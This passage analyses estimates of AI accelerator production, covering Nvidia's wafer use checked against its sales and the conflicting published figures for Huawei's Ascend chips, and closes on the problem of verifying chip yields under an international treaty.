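The result still depends on the distributions the modeller chooses. In an earlier version of its model, Epoch AI gave each input a triangular distribution, defined by a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. According to its list of changes, it now uses log-normal distributions for chip prices, meaning that the logarithm of the price follows a bell curve. That change had only a minor effect.

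The assumption that the inputs are independent matters more. The earlier version drew each input separately, but Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell dies come from closely related TSMC processes, so an estimator who overestimates the yield of one will probably overestimate the yield of the other. Separate draws let these errors cancel, which makes the total look more certain than it is. A simulation can avoid this by drawing one yield error and applying it to every related chip.

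The simulation also can't vary the choices that the modeller fixed. The earlier version assumed that half of Nvidia's unfinished inventory had reached packaging, while the current one assumes 70 per cent. Changes between the versions moved the estimated AI share of advanced wafers from about 12 per cent to about 10 per cent. A 90 per cent range covers only the uncertainty within one version of a model, so the true uncertainty is larger.

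### How a ceiling removes the top of a range

An accelerator also needs memory and packaging, so an estimate of the supply of either puts an upper limit on production. If the factory in the example had only enough memory for 200,000 accelerators, about a third of the simulated outcomes would be too high.

If the maker could have stored surplus dies, the estimator should cap outcomes above 200,000 at that number. The range becomes 95,000 to 200,000, and the middle estimate stays at 171,000. If the maker would never have produced dies it couldn't use, the estimator should discard outcomes above 200,000, because they are evidence that the assumed yield or share was too high. The middle estimate then falls to about 147,000. In both cases, the ceiling barely changes the bottom of the range.

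The ceiling on Nvidia's production is quite low. Epoch AI estimates that the company used $24.3 billion of high-bandwidth memory in 2025, out of a world market of $35 billion, and that the four big American designers together used about 90 per cent. If Nvidia had bought all the rest, it would have had about $3.5 billion more, enough for 14 per cent more accelerators of the same kinds. The same calculation for CoWoS packaging allows about 22 per cent more. Logic wafers set no useful limit, because around 90 per cent of them went to other products.

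Figures for the size of the memory market come from suppliers and investment banks, not from Nvidia's sales, so the ceiling adds new information. The ceiling is approximate because converting chips into dollars of memory requires assumed prices, and Nvidia could have used memory it bought earlier. In about 5 per cent of Epoch AI's simulated outcomes for 2025, the four designers used more memory than the world produced. The equivalent figure for packaging was approximately zero.

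### From Nvidia's sales back to its wafers

Nvidia is the best available test of the method because it publishes detailed revenue and has disclosed some unit sales. Epoch AI is most confident in the Nvidia estimates in *AI Chip Sales*, its dataset covering several designers. Most of the dataset's 90 per cent ranges extend a factor of about 1.5 either side of the middle value.

The model starts with Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware, which was $111.0 billion in the nine months to October 2025. Epoch AI splits each quarter's revenue among products, using Nvidia's remarks to investors. It then divides each product's revenue by an estimated average price.

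| Product | Price range | Known within |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200, sold in 2025 | $22,000 to $30,000 | 1.17 |
| H20, sold in 2025 | $10,000 to $13,000 | 1.14 |
| B200 in a GB200 system | $33,000 to $42,000 | 1.13 |
| B300 in a GB300 system | $38,000 to $49,000 | 1.14 |

The GB200 and GB300 systems combine Blackwell accelerators with an ordinary processor. The price ranges are much narrower than the plausible ranges for yield, which is the main reason to start an estimate from sales figures when they exist.

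Next, Epoch AI adds accelerators that Nvidia had made but not sold. Nvidia's finished goods were worth $8.8 billion in January 2026, and about $2.45 billion of that was H200s. The remaining $6.35 billion would be about 990,000 accelerators at $6,400 each, the estimated cost of a B200. The true number is probably lower because most were B300s, which carry more memory and so cost more. The model then calculates how many wafers all these chips required, using the formula and the delay described earlier.

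Nvidia used an estimated 7.4 per cent of the world's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2025. The estimated supply was 3.83 million, so Nvidia used about 283,000. An error in the supply estimate doesn't affect this count, because the percentage was calculated by dividing by the same estimate. One passage in the methodology describes the shares as portions of TSMC's output alone, which would reduce the count to 255,000. But 283,000 is the better figure because the methodology's calculation uses world supply.

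The square-root formula gives a rough range for the number of wafers. If Nvidia's unit count is known within a factor of 1.2 (an illustrative figure), packaging within 1.03 and die sites within 1.04, and yield is known only to be between 50 and 85 per cent, then the number of wafers is known within a factor of about 1.4, which gives a range of 204,000 to 392,000. Yield accounts for two-thirds of the variance.

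### A forecast nearly twice as high

In February 2025 the investment bank Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would use 535,000 wafers that year, 1.9 times the figure derived from sales. The B200 alone would need 220,000. Tom's Hardware took these numbers from a chart that a user had posted on X and didn't specify whether they refer to logic or packaging wafers.

The 535,000 wafers seem more likely to be logic wafers than packaging wafers. The article links the high demand to the size of Nvidia's compute dies, and a later Morgan Stanley forecast, reposted by Longport, lists "AI computing wafers" separately from CoWoS capacity. The bank also expected Nvidia to need about 595,000 packaging wafers in 2026, according to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). If Nvidia had used 535,000 packaging wafers in 2025, its use would have been set to grow by only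 11 per cent in 2026, while total capacity grew much faster. The revenue in the chart doesn't show which kind of wafer was counted, because it works out at about $26,500 per B200 wafer, more than Epoch AI's price for either kind.

The figure of 535,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales if it counts logic wafers. At 64 die sites per wafer and a packaging yield of 95 per cent, those wafers would supply 16.3 million working dies at a sellable yield of 50 per cent, or 27.6 million at a sellable yield of 85 per cent. In October 2025 Nvidia expected to have sold 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs by the end of 2026, according to CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025). Jensen Huang was counting dies, so one year's wafers would have covered most or all of the sales he expected over about two years.

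At yields of 50 to 85 per cent, 220,000 wafers would make 3.3 million to 5.7 million B200s. Epoch AI estimates from its sales model that only 1.6 million had been sold by October 2025, along with 940,000 B300s. The forecast was probably too high, or it counted more than accelerator dies. It also came before the export restrictions of April 2025 and before Nvidia sped up its switch from the B200 to the B300.

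Packaging estimates agree much more closely. Epoch AI estimates 377,000 CoWoS wafers for Nvidia in 2025, based on Nvidia's sales figures. The supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo put the company's orders at about 370,000. He thought that rumours of a cut from over 400,000 to 380,000 came from people who had expected too much. For 2024, JP Morgan estimated 192,000 wafers and Epoch AI 187,000.

This is good evidence for the number of accelerators, because an analyst's estimate based on orders and a model's estimate based on revenue can be wrong for different reasons. It doesn't help estimate die yield, though, because each package takes up the same space on a packaging wafer however many compute dies failed before assembly.

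### The H20 write-down

In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for exports of the H20 to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments as a result (NVIDIA, 2025). The write-down puts a dollar value on the stock of a single accelerator, which is rarely available.

Only $1.9 billion of the charge was for H20 inventory, according to Nvidia's filing for the same quarter (NVIDIA, 2025). The other $2.6 billion was for orders Nvidia had placed with suppliers. Epoch AI divides the $1.9 billion by its estimate of what an H20 costs to make and gets 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which implies a cost of about $2,700 to $3,200 each.

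Using the wrong figures from the accounts would have produced very different estimates. Dividing the full $4.5 billion by the same cost gives 1.4 to 1.7 million chips. Dividing the $1.9 billion by a selling price of $11,400 gives 167,000.

In July, unnamed sources put the existing stock of H20s at 600,000 to 700,000, according to Business Day's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips for China, boosting TSMC production* (2025). That range matches the calculation exactly and is plausible, at roughly two quarters of sales. But Nvidia had published the write-down two months earlier, so the sources, or whoever informed them, could have made a similar calculation. The match is much stronger evidence if they were reporting a count from inside the supply chain. The inventory may also have included partly finished chips, in which case there were fewer complete ones.

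Even a fully independent match would be weak evidence about yield, because the compute die is a small part of an H20's cost. If a wafer costs $17,500 and has 64 die sites, each good die costs about $550 at a yield of 50 per cent and $320 at 85 per cent. The difference is about 8 per cent of the accelerator's total cost. The write-down therefore mainly tests the assumed costs of memory, packaging and other parts.

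### Running the wafers forward

Wafer counts and disclosed sales have to cover matching periods to be compared. Nvidia shipped six million Blackwell dies over four quarters, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025), which cites remarks Huang made in late October 2025. If dies are sold ten weeks after their wafers are completed, these came from wafers completed between about late August 2024 and mid-August 2025. Epoch AI's shares imply about 135,000 Nvidia wafers in 2024 and 283,000 in 2025. If production grew steadily, about 230,000 of those wafers were completed in this period.

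Those wafers had 14.7 million die sites. If 95 per cent of packages worked, die yields of 50 to 85 per cent would give 7.0 to 11.9 million dies in finished accelerators.

Nvidia also made Hoppers in the same period, so the six million Blackwell dies are only part of the total. The Hopper figures have to come mostly from Epoch AI's estimates, which suggest that Nvidia sold about 1.4 million H200s and H20s from November 2024 to March 2025 and perhaps 0.5 million more by October, and made about 1.2 million that it did not sell. Adding these to the Blackwell dies gives about 9 million, which is well inside the range. That total corresponds to a yield of about 65 per cent, or somewhat more if Nvidia also had unsold Blackwells.

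This test is mostly circular, because the 230,000 wafers came from dividing estimated sales by an assumed yield, and the forward calculation multiplies by a yield again. The result shows that the wafer counts, delays and die counts are consistent with each other, but not that 65 per cent of Nvidia's dies were sellable. If the true yield had been 50 per cent, Nvidia would have used about 30 per cent more wafers for the same sales, and we couldn't have detected the difference from the sales figures.

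An outside production estimate reduces the circularity. An analyst note reposted on Webull in July 2025 forecast that TSMC would make 5.1 million Blackwell chips that year. These must be packages, because 5.1 million dies would be fewer than Nvidia had shipped by October. TrendForce's *Blackwell to Account for Over 80% of NVIDIA’s High-End GPU Shipments* (2025) forecast that Blackwell would make up more than 80 per cent of Nvidia's high-end shipments in 2025, so there would be at most about 1.3 million Hoppers. At two dies per Blackwell and one per Hopper, these chips would need up to 11.5 million dies.

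Making those dies from 283,000 wafers would take a yield of 67 per cent. If the year's chips came from wafers completed ten weeks earlier on average, the wafer count falls to about 255,000 and the required yield rises to 74 per cent. Both yields are plausible for a mature process that salvages flawed dies. However, the 5.1 million was a forecast, and the wafer count depends on Epoch AI's assumption about yield.

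### Prices adjusted to fit the disclosure

Nvidia's disclosed sales also allow a direct test of the revenue model, before any conversion into wafers. Both sets of figures exclude China.

| Sales to October 2025 | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's disclosure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |

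The totals agree closely partly because errors cancel out. Epoch AI suggests it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, or used Blackwell prices that were slightly too high. Counted in dies, the model's total is 9.4 million, 6 per cent below Nvidia's 10 million.

The Hopper comparison can't independently confirm Epoch AI's price assumptions, because Nvidia's disclosure helped to set them. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that a programming error had made its model use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Correcting the error raised the estimate of H100 and H200 sales above the number Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI revised its price assumptions upwards, which brought the total almost back to where it had been. This was a sensible use of the evidence, and the better prices should improve estimates for other periods.

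The Blackwell figure is a better test because the model's estimate still doesn't match it. But the revenue and unit sales both come from Nvidia, and Huang gave round numbers. Even if the two figures agree, the number of wafers could remain uncertain.

In early January 2026, before Amazon had disclosed a total, Epoch AI estimated that the company had 2.5 million Trainium2 accelerators. It based this mainly on satellite images of data centres, company statements and guesses about what share of the chips those sites held. A month later Amazon announced 1.4 million. The estimate was 1.8 times the announced number, a larger error than the factor of 1.5 typical of the dataset's ranges. This was a harder test than any of the Nvidia comparisons because the disclosure came after the estimate, but it tested a different method on a company with much less public data.

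## Huawei's Ascend chips: why published estimates disagree

Estimates of how many Ascend accelerators Huawei would make in 2025 range from 200,000 to 805,000. Huawei keeps its production figures secret, so outsiders can't check the estimates against company disclosures as they can with Nvidia. Some of the estimates conflict less than they seem to because they count different things.

### What each estimate counts

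The US government gave the lowest figure. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes Jeffrey Kessler telling Congress in June 2025 that Huawei's "production capacity" for the year was "at or below 200,000". This is an upper limit on what Huawei could make. It is unclear from the statement whether the figure includes accelerators assembled from dies Huawei already had in storage.

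Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at the investment bank Mizuho, predicted 700,000 shipments, according to TechNode. SemiAnalysis estimated shipments of 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, with dies from both TSMC and SMIC.

A September 2025 Bloomberg report, carried by Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, cites people familiar with Huawei's plans who expected about 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2025. Of these, 200,000 were for sale and 100,000 for Huawei's own cloud business and possibly some state projects. The 300,000 covers only the 910C and looks far below SemiAnalysis's total. The same people said Huawei would have up to a million dies for all its Ascends that year. The 910Cs, with two dies each, would use 600,000. If the remaining dies, up to 400,000, went into single-die 910Bs, Huawei would have up to 700,000 accelerators in total, the same as Mizuho's figure.

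Their plan for 2026 was 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a new model with four dies. Together these need exactly 1.6 million dies, the total they gave. That leaves no room for packaging losses, so they were probably counting only dies that would end up in finished products.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, uses two scenarios for Huawei's 2025 production, 400,000 and 800,000 chips. McGuire describes the higher figure as double the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. McGuire also attributes to SemiAnalysis a forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, whereas the SemiAnalysis article gives 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026. The 400,000 scenario therefore seems to rest partly on a misreading.

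| Source | Date | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mizuho, via TechNode | May 2025 | Shipments of all 910 models | 700,000 | None given |
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | Upper limit on production capacity | 200,000 | None given |
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | Shipments, using TSMC and SMIC dies | 805,000 | Up to 300,000, with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Bloomberg, via Gulf News | September 2025 | Planned 910Cs only | 300,000 | 600,000 |
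| McGuire | December 2025 | Two production scenarios | 400,000 or 800,000 | 1 million or 2 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | All Ascends produced | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The estimates for 2025 that cover every Ascend model are fairly close, at 700,000 to 805,000. They may not be independent, since Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for some of its memory data. They differ much more on the product mix. SemiAnalysis estimated that 653,000 of its 805,000 were 910Cs, more than twice Bloomberg's number for that model.

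### Rebuilding the totals from SMIC's wafers

Sources agree fairly well about SMIC's total capacity. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from March 2025, put SMIC's 7 nm output at 20,000 wafers a month and reported a target of 50,000 by the end of the year. SemiAnalysis expected all of SMIC's advanced processes together to reach 45,000 wafers a month by then, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

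The number of wafers that carried AI dies is much less certain. Zafar, in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, reports that the bank forecast 7,000 wafers a month in 2025, mostly for Ascends, rising to 18,000 by 2027. The 2025 figure is about 16 per cent of SemiAnalysis's estimate of year-end capacity.

The number of die sites is hardly in dispute. CSIS counts roughly 80 per wafer for the 910B, and Morgan Stanley uses 78.

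Reported yields run from 20 to 40 per cent. A source told CSIS that about 16 of the 80 dies, or 20 per cent, were fully functional. Mizuho and Morgan Stanley used about 30 per cent. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield had risen to about 40 per cent, but CSIS's sources said this was wrong. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that work with reduced performance.

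SMIC's yield on Huawei's phone processors, which CSIS puts at 50 to 70 per cent, provides a test of that explanation. If those dies are the size of the Kirin 9020, the Poisson model gives a defect-free yield of only 3 to 18 per cent for the 910B. Strong clustering of defects would raise the upper figure to 26 per cent. For 40 per cent of 910B dies to be defect-free, phone yields would have to be at least 80 per cent. So 40 per cent is believable as a sellable yield that includes salvaged dies, but not as a defect-free yield. CSIS adds that Huawei's customers have little demand for degraded chips, which would limit how many salvaged dies Huawei could sell.

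The table combines these inputs, assuming 80 sites per wafer and a constant rate all year.

| Wafers a month for Ascends | Good dies a year at 20% | At 30% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 (Morgan Stanley's AI wafers) | 1.3 million | 2.0 million | 2.7 million |
| 20,000 (SMIC's 7 nm output in early 2025) | 3.8 million | 5.8 million | 7.7 million |
| 45,000 (SemiAnalysis's total capacity) | 8.6 million | 13.0 million | 17.3 million |
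| 50,000 (SMIC's reported target) | 9.6 million | 14.4 million | 19.2 million |

CSIS calculates the bottom row by month. Fifty thousand wafers have 4 million die sites, which give 800,000 good dies at a yield of 20 per cent, enough for 400,000 910Cs. This monthly figure is easy to mistake for an annual one, particularly as it matches McGuire's lower scenario for 2025. The annual total would be 4.8 million 910Cs, or 3.6 million after the 25 per cent packaging loss that CSIS reports. If capacity grew evenly from 20,000 to 50,000 wafers a month during the year, the total after packaging loss would be about 2.5 million.

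CSIS thinks SMIC is unlikely to use all its 7 nm wafers for Ascend chips. Huawei needs some for phones, laptops and telecoms equipment, and SMIC has other customers.

Most of the disagreement comes from the share of wafers used for Ascends. Raising the yield from 20 to 40 per cent doubles the number of dies, and making 910Bs instead of 910Cs doubles the number of accelerators. Going from 7,000 to 50,000 wafers multiplies both by about seven. Measured by squared logarithms, as in the Nvidia calculation, the wafer count accounts for about 80 per cent of the combined spread. Nearly all of that 80 per cent comes from the share, because the estimates of total capacity are so close.

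The published totals require few wafers. At a yield of 20 per cent and with a quarter of packages lost, 200,000 910Cs need about 2,800 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis's total of 805,000 Ascends needs about 10,100, or 6,800 if the yield is 30 per cent. The lower figure is close to Morgan Stanley's 7,000, so SMIC could have made every die in SemiAnalysis's total if the bank's inputs are right.

Those inputs come from a snippet of the bank's report posted on social media, and they aren't fully consistent. Zafar gives expected 2025 revenue of 58.5 million yuan and a price of 50,000 yuan per 910B, which would mean sales of 1,170 chips. The revenue must be 58.5 billion yuan, which gives 1.17 million chips. But 7,000 wafers a month, with 78 dies per wafer and a 30 per cent yield, would produce 1.97 million chips in a year. The numbers would roughly agree if SMIC reached 7,000 wafers a month only late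 in the year and averaged about 4,200.

### "Millions" of dies from 20,000 wafers

SemiAnalysis claimed that 20,000 wafers a month are enough for "millions" of Ascend dies a month. For the 910, that looked unachievable on die area alone, because each wafer has room for 80 dies and the monthly total could not exceed 1.6 million even without losses. Yields of 20 to 40 per cent reduce that to between 320,000 and 640,000. The Ascend 950 has smaller dies, but SMIC would still need a yield of 68 per cent to make 2 million a month.

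The most charitable reading is that the article should say "a year" instead of "a month". This fits another passage in it, according to which SMIC could make more than a million dies with a share of its capacity "as low as single digit percentages". Nine per cent of 45,000 wafers a month is about 4,000, which would produce 1.2 million dies a year at a yield of 30 per cent. Those wafers couldn't produce a million dies a month, because they would have only 324,000 die sites in that time.

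Anyone who takes the mistaken sentence literally would overestimate production. Two million dies a month would be enough for 12 million 910Cs a year before packaging losses, which is 15 times SemiAnalysis's own total for 2025.

The article forecasts that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were no constraint. This remains hard to reconcile with 20,000 wafers a month, even on the annual reading. Those chips would need at least 10 million dies. To get that many from 20,000 wafers a month, SMIC would need a yield of 52 per cent with no packaging losses, or 69 per cent if a quarter of packages failed. SemiAnalysis calls its yield forecasts conservative, so it may have assumed more wafers.

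### The dies that TSMC made

Huawei obtained Ascend dies from TSMC as well as SMIC, going through other companies because US export controls barred it from using TSMC. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) say in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an earlier SemiAnalysis article, that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through a company called Sophgo. They put the total from TSMC at 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Government officials told CSIS that the total was more than 2 million.

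If the $500 million and the 2.9 million dies are both right, dividing the money by the number of wafers needed to make the dies should give a plausible price per wafer. That number depends on TSMC's yield. CSIS puts the defect-free yield of TSMC's 7 nm process at about 41.5 per cent when Nvidia moved to it in 2020. If that figure was for the 826-square-millimetre A100, the Poisson model gives 49 per cent for the smaller 910B. If 60 per cent of the die's area can tolerate flaws, as assumed for the H100, about 75 per cent of the dies are sellable.

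| Share of die sites used | Wafers needed for 2.9 million dies | Implied price per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 49% (flawless dies only) | 74,000 | $6,800 |
| 75% (with salvage) | 48,000 | $10,400 |
| 100% (upper limit) | 36,000 | $13,800 |

TSMC doesn't publish its 7 nm prices. Epoch AI estimates that wafers from the next generation, 5 nm, cost $16,000 to $19,000, and wafers from an older process should cost less. All three implied prices are consistent with that, so the two figures are compatible, but this is a loose check. The figures would conflict if 7 nm wafers cost as much as 5 nm ones, because at $17,500 each, $500 million would buy wafers with room for only 2.3 million dies.

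The two die counts may describe the same wafers. At an illustrative price of $10,000 per wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, with room for 4 million dies. About 2 million of those dies would be flawless, close to the CSIS figure, and 3 million would be sellable, close to the SemiAnalysis figure. This could be a coincidence, since the price is only a round number and the officials said "more than" 2 million.

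TSMC says it has stopped making and selling these chips. Notebookcheck reports that when a newly opened 910C turned out to contain a TSMC die, TSMC replied that it was the same die analysts had examined in October 2024. Patel and colleagues mention a rumour that Huawei was still getting wafers through another intermediary, but could not verify it. SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out by about June 2026.

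### Why teardowns undermine yields inferred from sales

In October 2025 TechInsights reported finding TSMC dies in multiple samples of the 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Six months earlier, Patel and colleagues had written that every 910B and 910C obtained by TechInsights, the US government and others contained TSMC dies.

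These findings are a problem for estimates of SMIC's yield that divide Huawei's sales by SMIC's wafers. SemiAnalysis's 805,000 Ascends for 2025 would need 1.94 million good dies if a quarter of packages fail. Morgan Stanley's 7,000 wafers a month provide 6.72 million die sites over a year. If SMIC made all the dies, its yield was 29 per cent, which would support the 30 per cent estimated by Mizuho and Morgan Stanley. SMIC's yield was 14 per cent if TSMC made half the dies, and 7 per cent if TSMC made three-quarters.

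TSMC could have supplied nearly all the dies in the Ascends that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. If all 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024 were 910Bs, then assuming the same packaging losses, the two years' shipments would have used about 2.6 million dies, fewer than the 2.9 million from TSMC. Huawei could then have reached SemiAnalysis's totals for both years without any dies from SMIC. But SemiAnalysis says only that most of the 2024 units were 910Bs, and a larger share of 910Cs would have used up the whole TSMC stock.

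McGuire suggests that SMIC may have made few or none of the dies in the 910B and 910C. McGuire also cites the Ascend 950, which Huawei planned for 2026 and which has a lower performance rating than the 910C. Huawei would have less reason to follow the 910C with a lower-rated chip if the 910C's dies could be made in China.

The step back is also consistent with SMIC making the larger dies at a low yield, which would have been enough reason to shrink them. CSIS's sources described SMIC's yield on the 910B, so they evidently believed that SMIC was making it. The teardowns can't settle whether it was, because the samples may have come from early batches, when Huawei still had plenty of TSMC dies. They do show that the sale of a chip isn't evidence that its dies came from a SMIC wafer.

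The mixture of die sources may also explain part of the gap between Kessler's estimate and SemiAnalysis's. If Kessler's 200,000 covered only accelerators with Chinese-made dies, adding 600,000 with TSMC dies would give roughly SemiAnalysis's total. His figure may instead have reflected the 200,000 910Cs that Huawei was offering to customers. SemiAnalysis offers neither explanation and calls the 200,000 "significantly off the mark".

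### Good dies without memory

SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would produce 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs in 2025, far more than Huawei could finish with the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) available to it. If these figures count accelerators, they imply about 2.5 million dies. McGuire reads them as 1.5 million dies, which would require 40 per cent fewer wafers.

China can't yet make much HBM, so Huawei has relied on a stockpile. SemiAnalysis estimates that Chinese buyers obtained 13 million stacks from abroad, including 7 million from Samsung in the month between when the US announced controls in December 2024 and when it enforced them. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile would be enough for 1.6 million 910Cs if Huawei received every stack and no packages failed.

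Epoch AI is less optimistic. It assumes that Huawei gets 80 per cent of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, and that 80 per cent of packages work. It then subtracts 7.6 million stacks for the 300,000 910Bs (four stacks each) and 610,000 910Cs made in late 2024 and 2025. That figure includes stacks lost in failed packages. The remaining 2.8 million would make 280,000 910Cs in 2026.

That remainder depends heavily on the share of the stockpile that Huawei is assumed to have received. At 70 per cent, Huawei had enough left for 150,000 910Cs, and at 90 per cent it had enough for 410,000. SemiAnalysis was more pessimistic and expected China to run short of foreign HBM by the end of 2025.

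The memory shortage can also make estimates of SMIC's yield based on accelerator sales too low. Suppose SMIC made 2 million good dies in a year and Huawei had memory for only half of them. An analyst who divided the number of dies in finished accelerators by the number of SMIC's die sites would get half the true yield. Overlooking TSMC's dies makes the estimate too high, and nobody outside the companies knows which error was larger in 2025.

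### Why the forecasts for 2026 are so far apart

SemiAnalysis forecasts at most 300,000 Ascends for 2026, while Epoch AI forecasts 1.5 million. Yet they nearly agree on how many accelerators China's own HBM could support. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI expects CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC, to produce enough HBM for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs.

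The rest of Epoch AI's total depends on other sources of memory:

| Source of memory | Accelerators in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lower-bandwidth memory, not HBM | 750,000 950PRs |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 910Cs |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 950DTs |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 950DTs |

SemiAnalysis had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for running the leading language models at scale. Ten days after SemiAnalysis published its article, Huawei released a roadmap that included the 950PR, a chip for processing prompts that makes up half of Epoch AI's total.

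The smuggling figures rest on much weaker evidence. Epoch AI looked for unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory, treated the excess as smuggled HBM priced at $15 a gigabyte, and assumed that Huawei received 80 per cent of it. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative. It also assumes that the smuggled memory was recent enough for the 950DT, whereas Patel and colleagues describe shipments of an older generation. If the memory was older, that would affect the 80,000 units from 2026, about 5 per cent of the total.

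Timing has a larger effect. Epoch AI treats published figures for CXMT's HBM capacity as rates reached at the end of each year, and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an accelerator. Together, these assumptions reduce its estimate of output from Chinese HBM by three quarters. Without them, Chinese HBM would be enough for about 960,000 accelerators, and the total for 2026 would be 2.2 million.

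Epoch AI notes that its median matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the 750,000 950PRs in Epoch AI's total also come from a press report of Huawei's plans. If Huawei fell short of that plan by a third, the total would drop to 1.25 million.

SMIC probably has enough wafers for 1.5 million Ascend chips. If 80 per cent of packages survive, the 950s need about 2.7 million dies and the 910Cs about 1.1 million. A wafer gives about 52 good dies for the 950 at the defect density implied by Epoch AI's phone-chip example, and 16 for the 910C at CSIS's yield of 20 per cent. Making both chips would therefore take around 10,000 wafers a month, a sixth of the capacity that SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026. Any remaining TSMC dies would reduce the number of wafers needed.

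News reports from autumn 2026 confirm that Huawei was short of chips, but they don't show how many it made. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that limited production capacity was keeping Huawei from meeting demand. The company had raised the 950DT's price by 60 per cent, telling customers that components were scarce. DeepSeek alone planned to install at least 160,000 950DTs in one data centre, half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, also writes that Huawei admits supply can't keep up. The shortage fits Epoch AI's view that memory limits production, but "components" could mean other parts too, and strong demand could cause a shortage at almost any level of production.

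### Reasons to expect more or fewer chips

SMIC has more room to expand than its output in early 2025 suggested. CSIS's sources said it already had enough lithography machines for 85,000 advanced wafers a month, counting its 14 nm lines, and mainly lacked American tools for etching, deposition and inspection. It then obtained many of those tools from other Chinese factories, including one of Huawei's, that had bought them legally. More inspection tools should raise yield as well as capacity. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes a possible strategy in which foundries like SMIC double their wafer capacity, and argues that smaller dies could reach reasonable yields and large volumes.

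An estimate based only on SMIC could also miss dies made at other factories. SemiAnalysis says Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, and cites reports that factories it believes Huawei controls could together produce more than SMIC by 2026. If those factories make Ascend dies in volume, even an accurate count of SMIC's wafers will understate total Ascend production.

One reason to favor lower totals is that the published teardowns of Ascend chips found foreign dies and foreign memory, and stocks of both are running out. Bloomberg's sources called yields underwhelming and said reported plans to triple China's overall chip production in 2026 were unrealistic. They attributed part of the shortage to the difficulty of joining two dies in one package, which extra wafers would not solve. Phone chips also remain a better commercial use of SMIC's wafers, as SemiAnalysis acknowledges,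 because their small dies yield much better.

Most of the people giving these numbers have a position to defend. Kessler was answering lawmakers who worried that China was gaining ground despite his department's controls. McGuire argues for keeping the controls on Nvidia's chips, and a weak Huawei supports that argument. SemiAnalysis wants tighter controls on memory, and its forecast of plentiful dies and scarce HBM makes memory look like the right target. Huawei's plans reach the press through people who may want customers to believe that supply is coming. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to estimates that show their inputs. Readers can recalculate Epoch AI's line by line, whereas Kessler published no working for his 200,000.

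## What records and samples would narrow the range

Only the chipmaker knows its true yield, which would be a weak point in any treaty that limited AI chips. Suppose a factory completes 10,000 wafers a month, each with 80 die sites, and declares a sellable yield of 40 per cent when the true figure is 50. It makes 4.8 million working dies a year but reports 3.84 million. The other 960,000, a fifth of its true output, appear in its books as rejects, so an inspector could count every wafer correctly and still miss them.

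If SMIC declared a yield of 40 per cent, it wouldn't look suspicious, because its reported yields run from 20 to 40 per cent. If the hidden dies went into Ascend 910Cs and a quarter of the packages failed, Huawei would have 360,000 undeclared accelerators, equal to about 284,000 H100s. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. It would also allow caps on yearly chip production, which would give makers a reason to understate their yields.

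The hidden dies would still need memory. At eight stacks per package, they would use 3.84 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, nearly twice what SemiAnalysis expected China's largest memory maker to produce in 2026. The draft treaty also covers memory factories, so a cheating chipmaker might have to store the dies or use slower memory.

### The comparison with missing plutonium

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. Plants process plutonium as liquid and powder, some of it sticks to the equipment, and the books never quite match the stock. Inspectors call the difference material unaccounted for, or MUF. A glossary entry, the U.S. Department of Energy's *material unaccounted for*, gives the formula:

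> MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the start of a period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock physically counted at the end.

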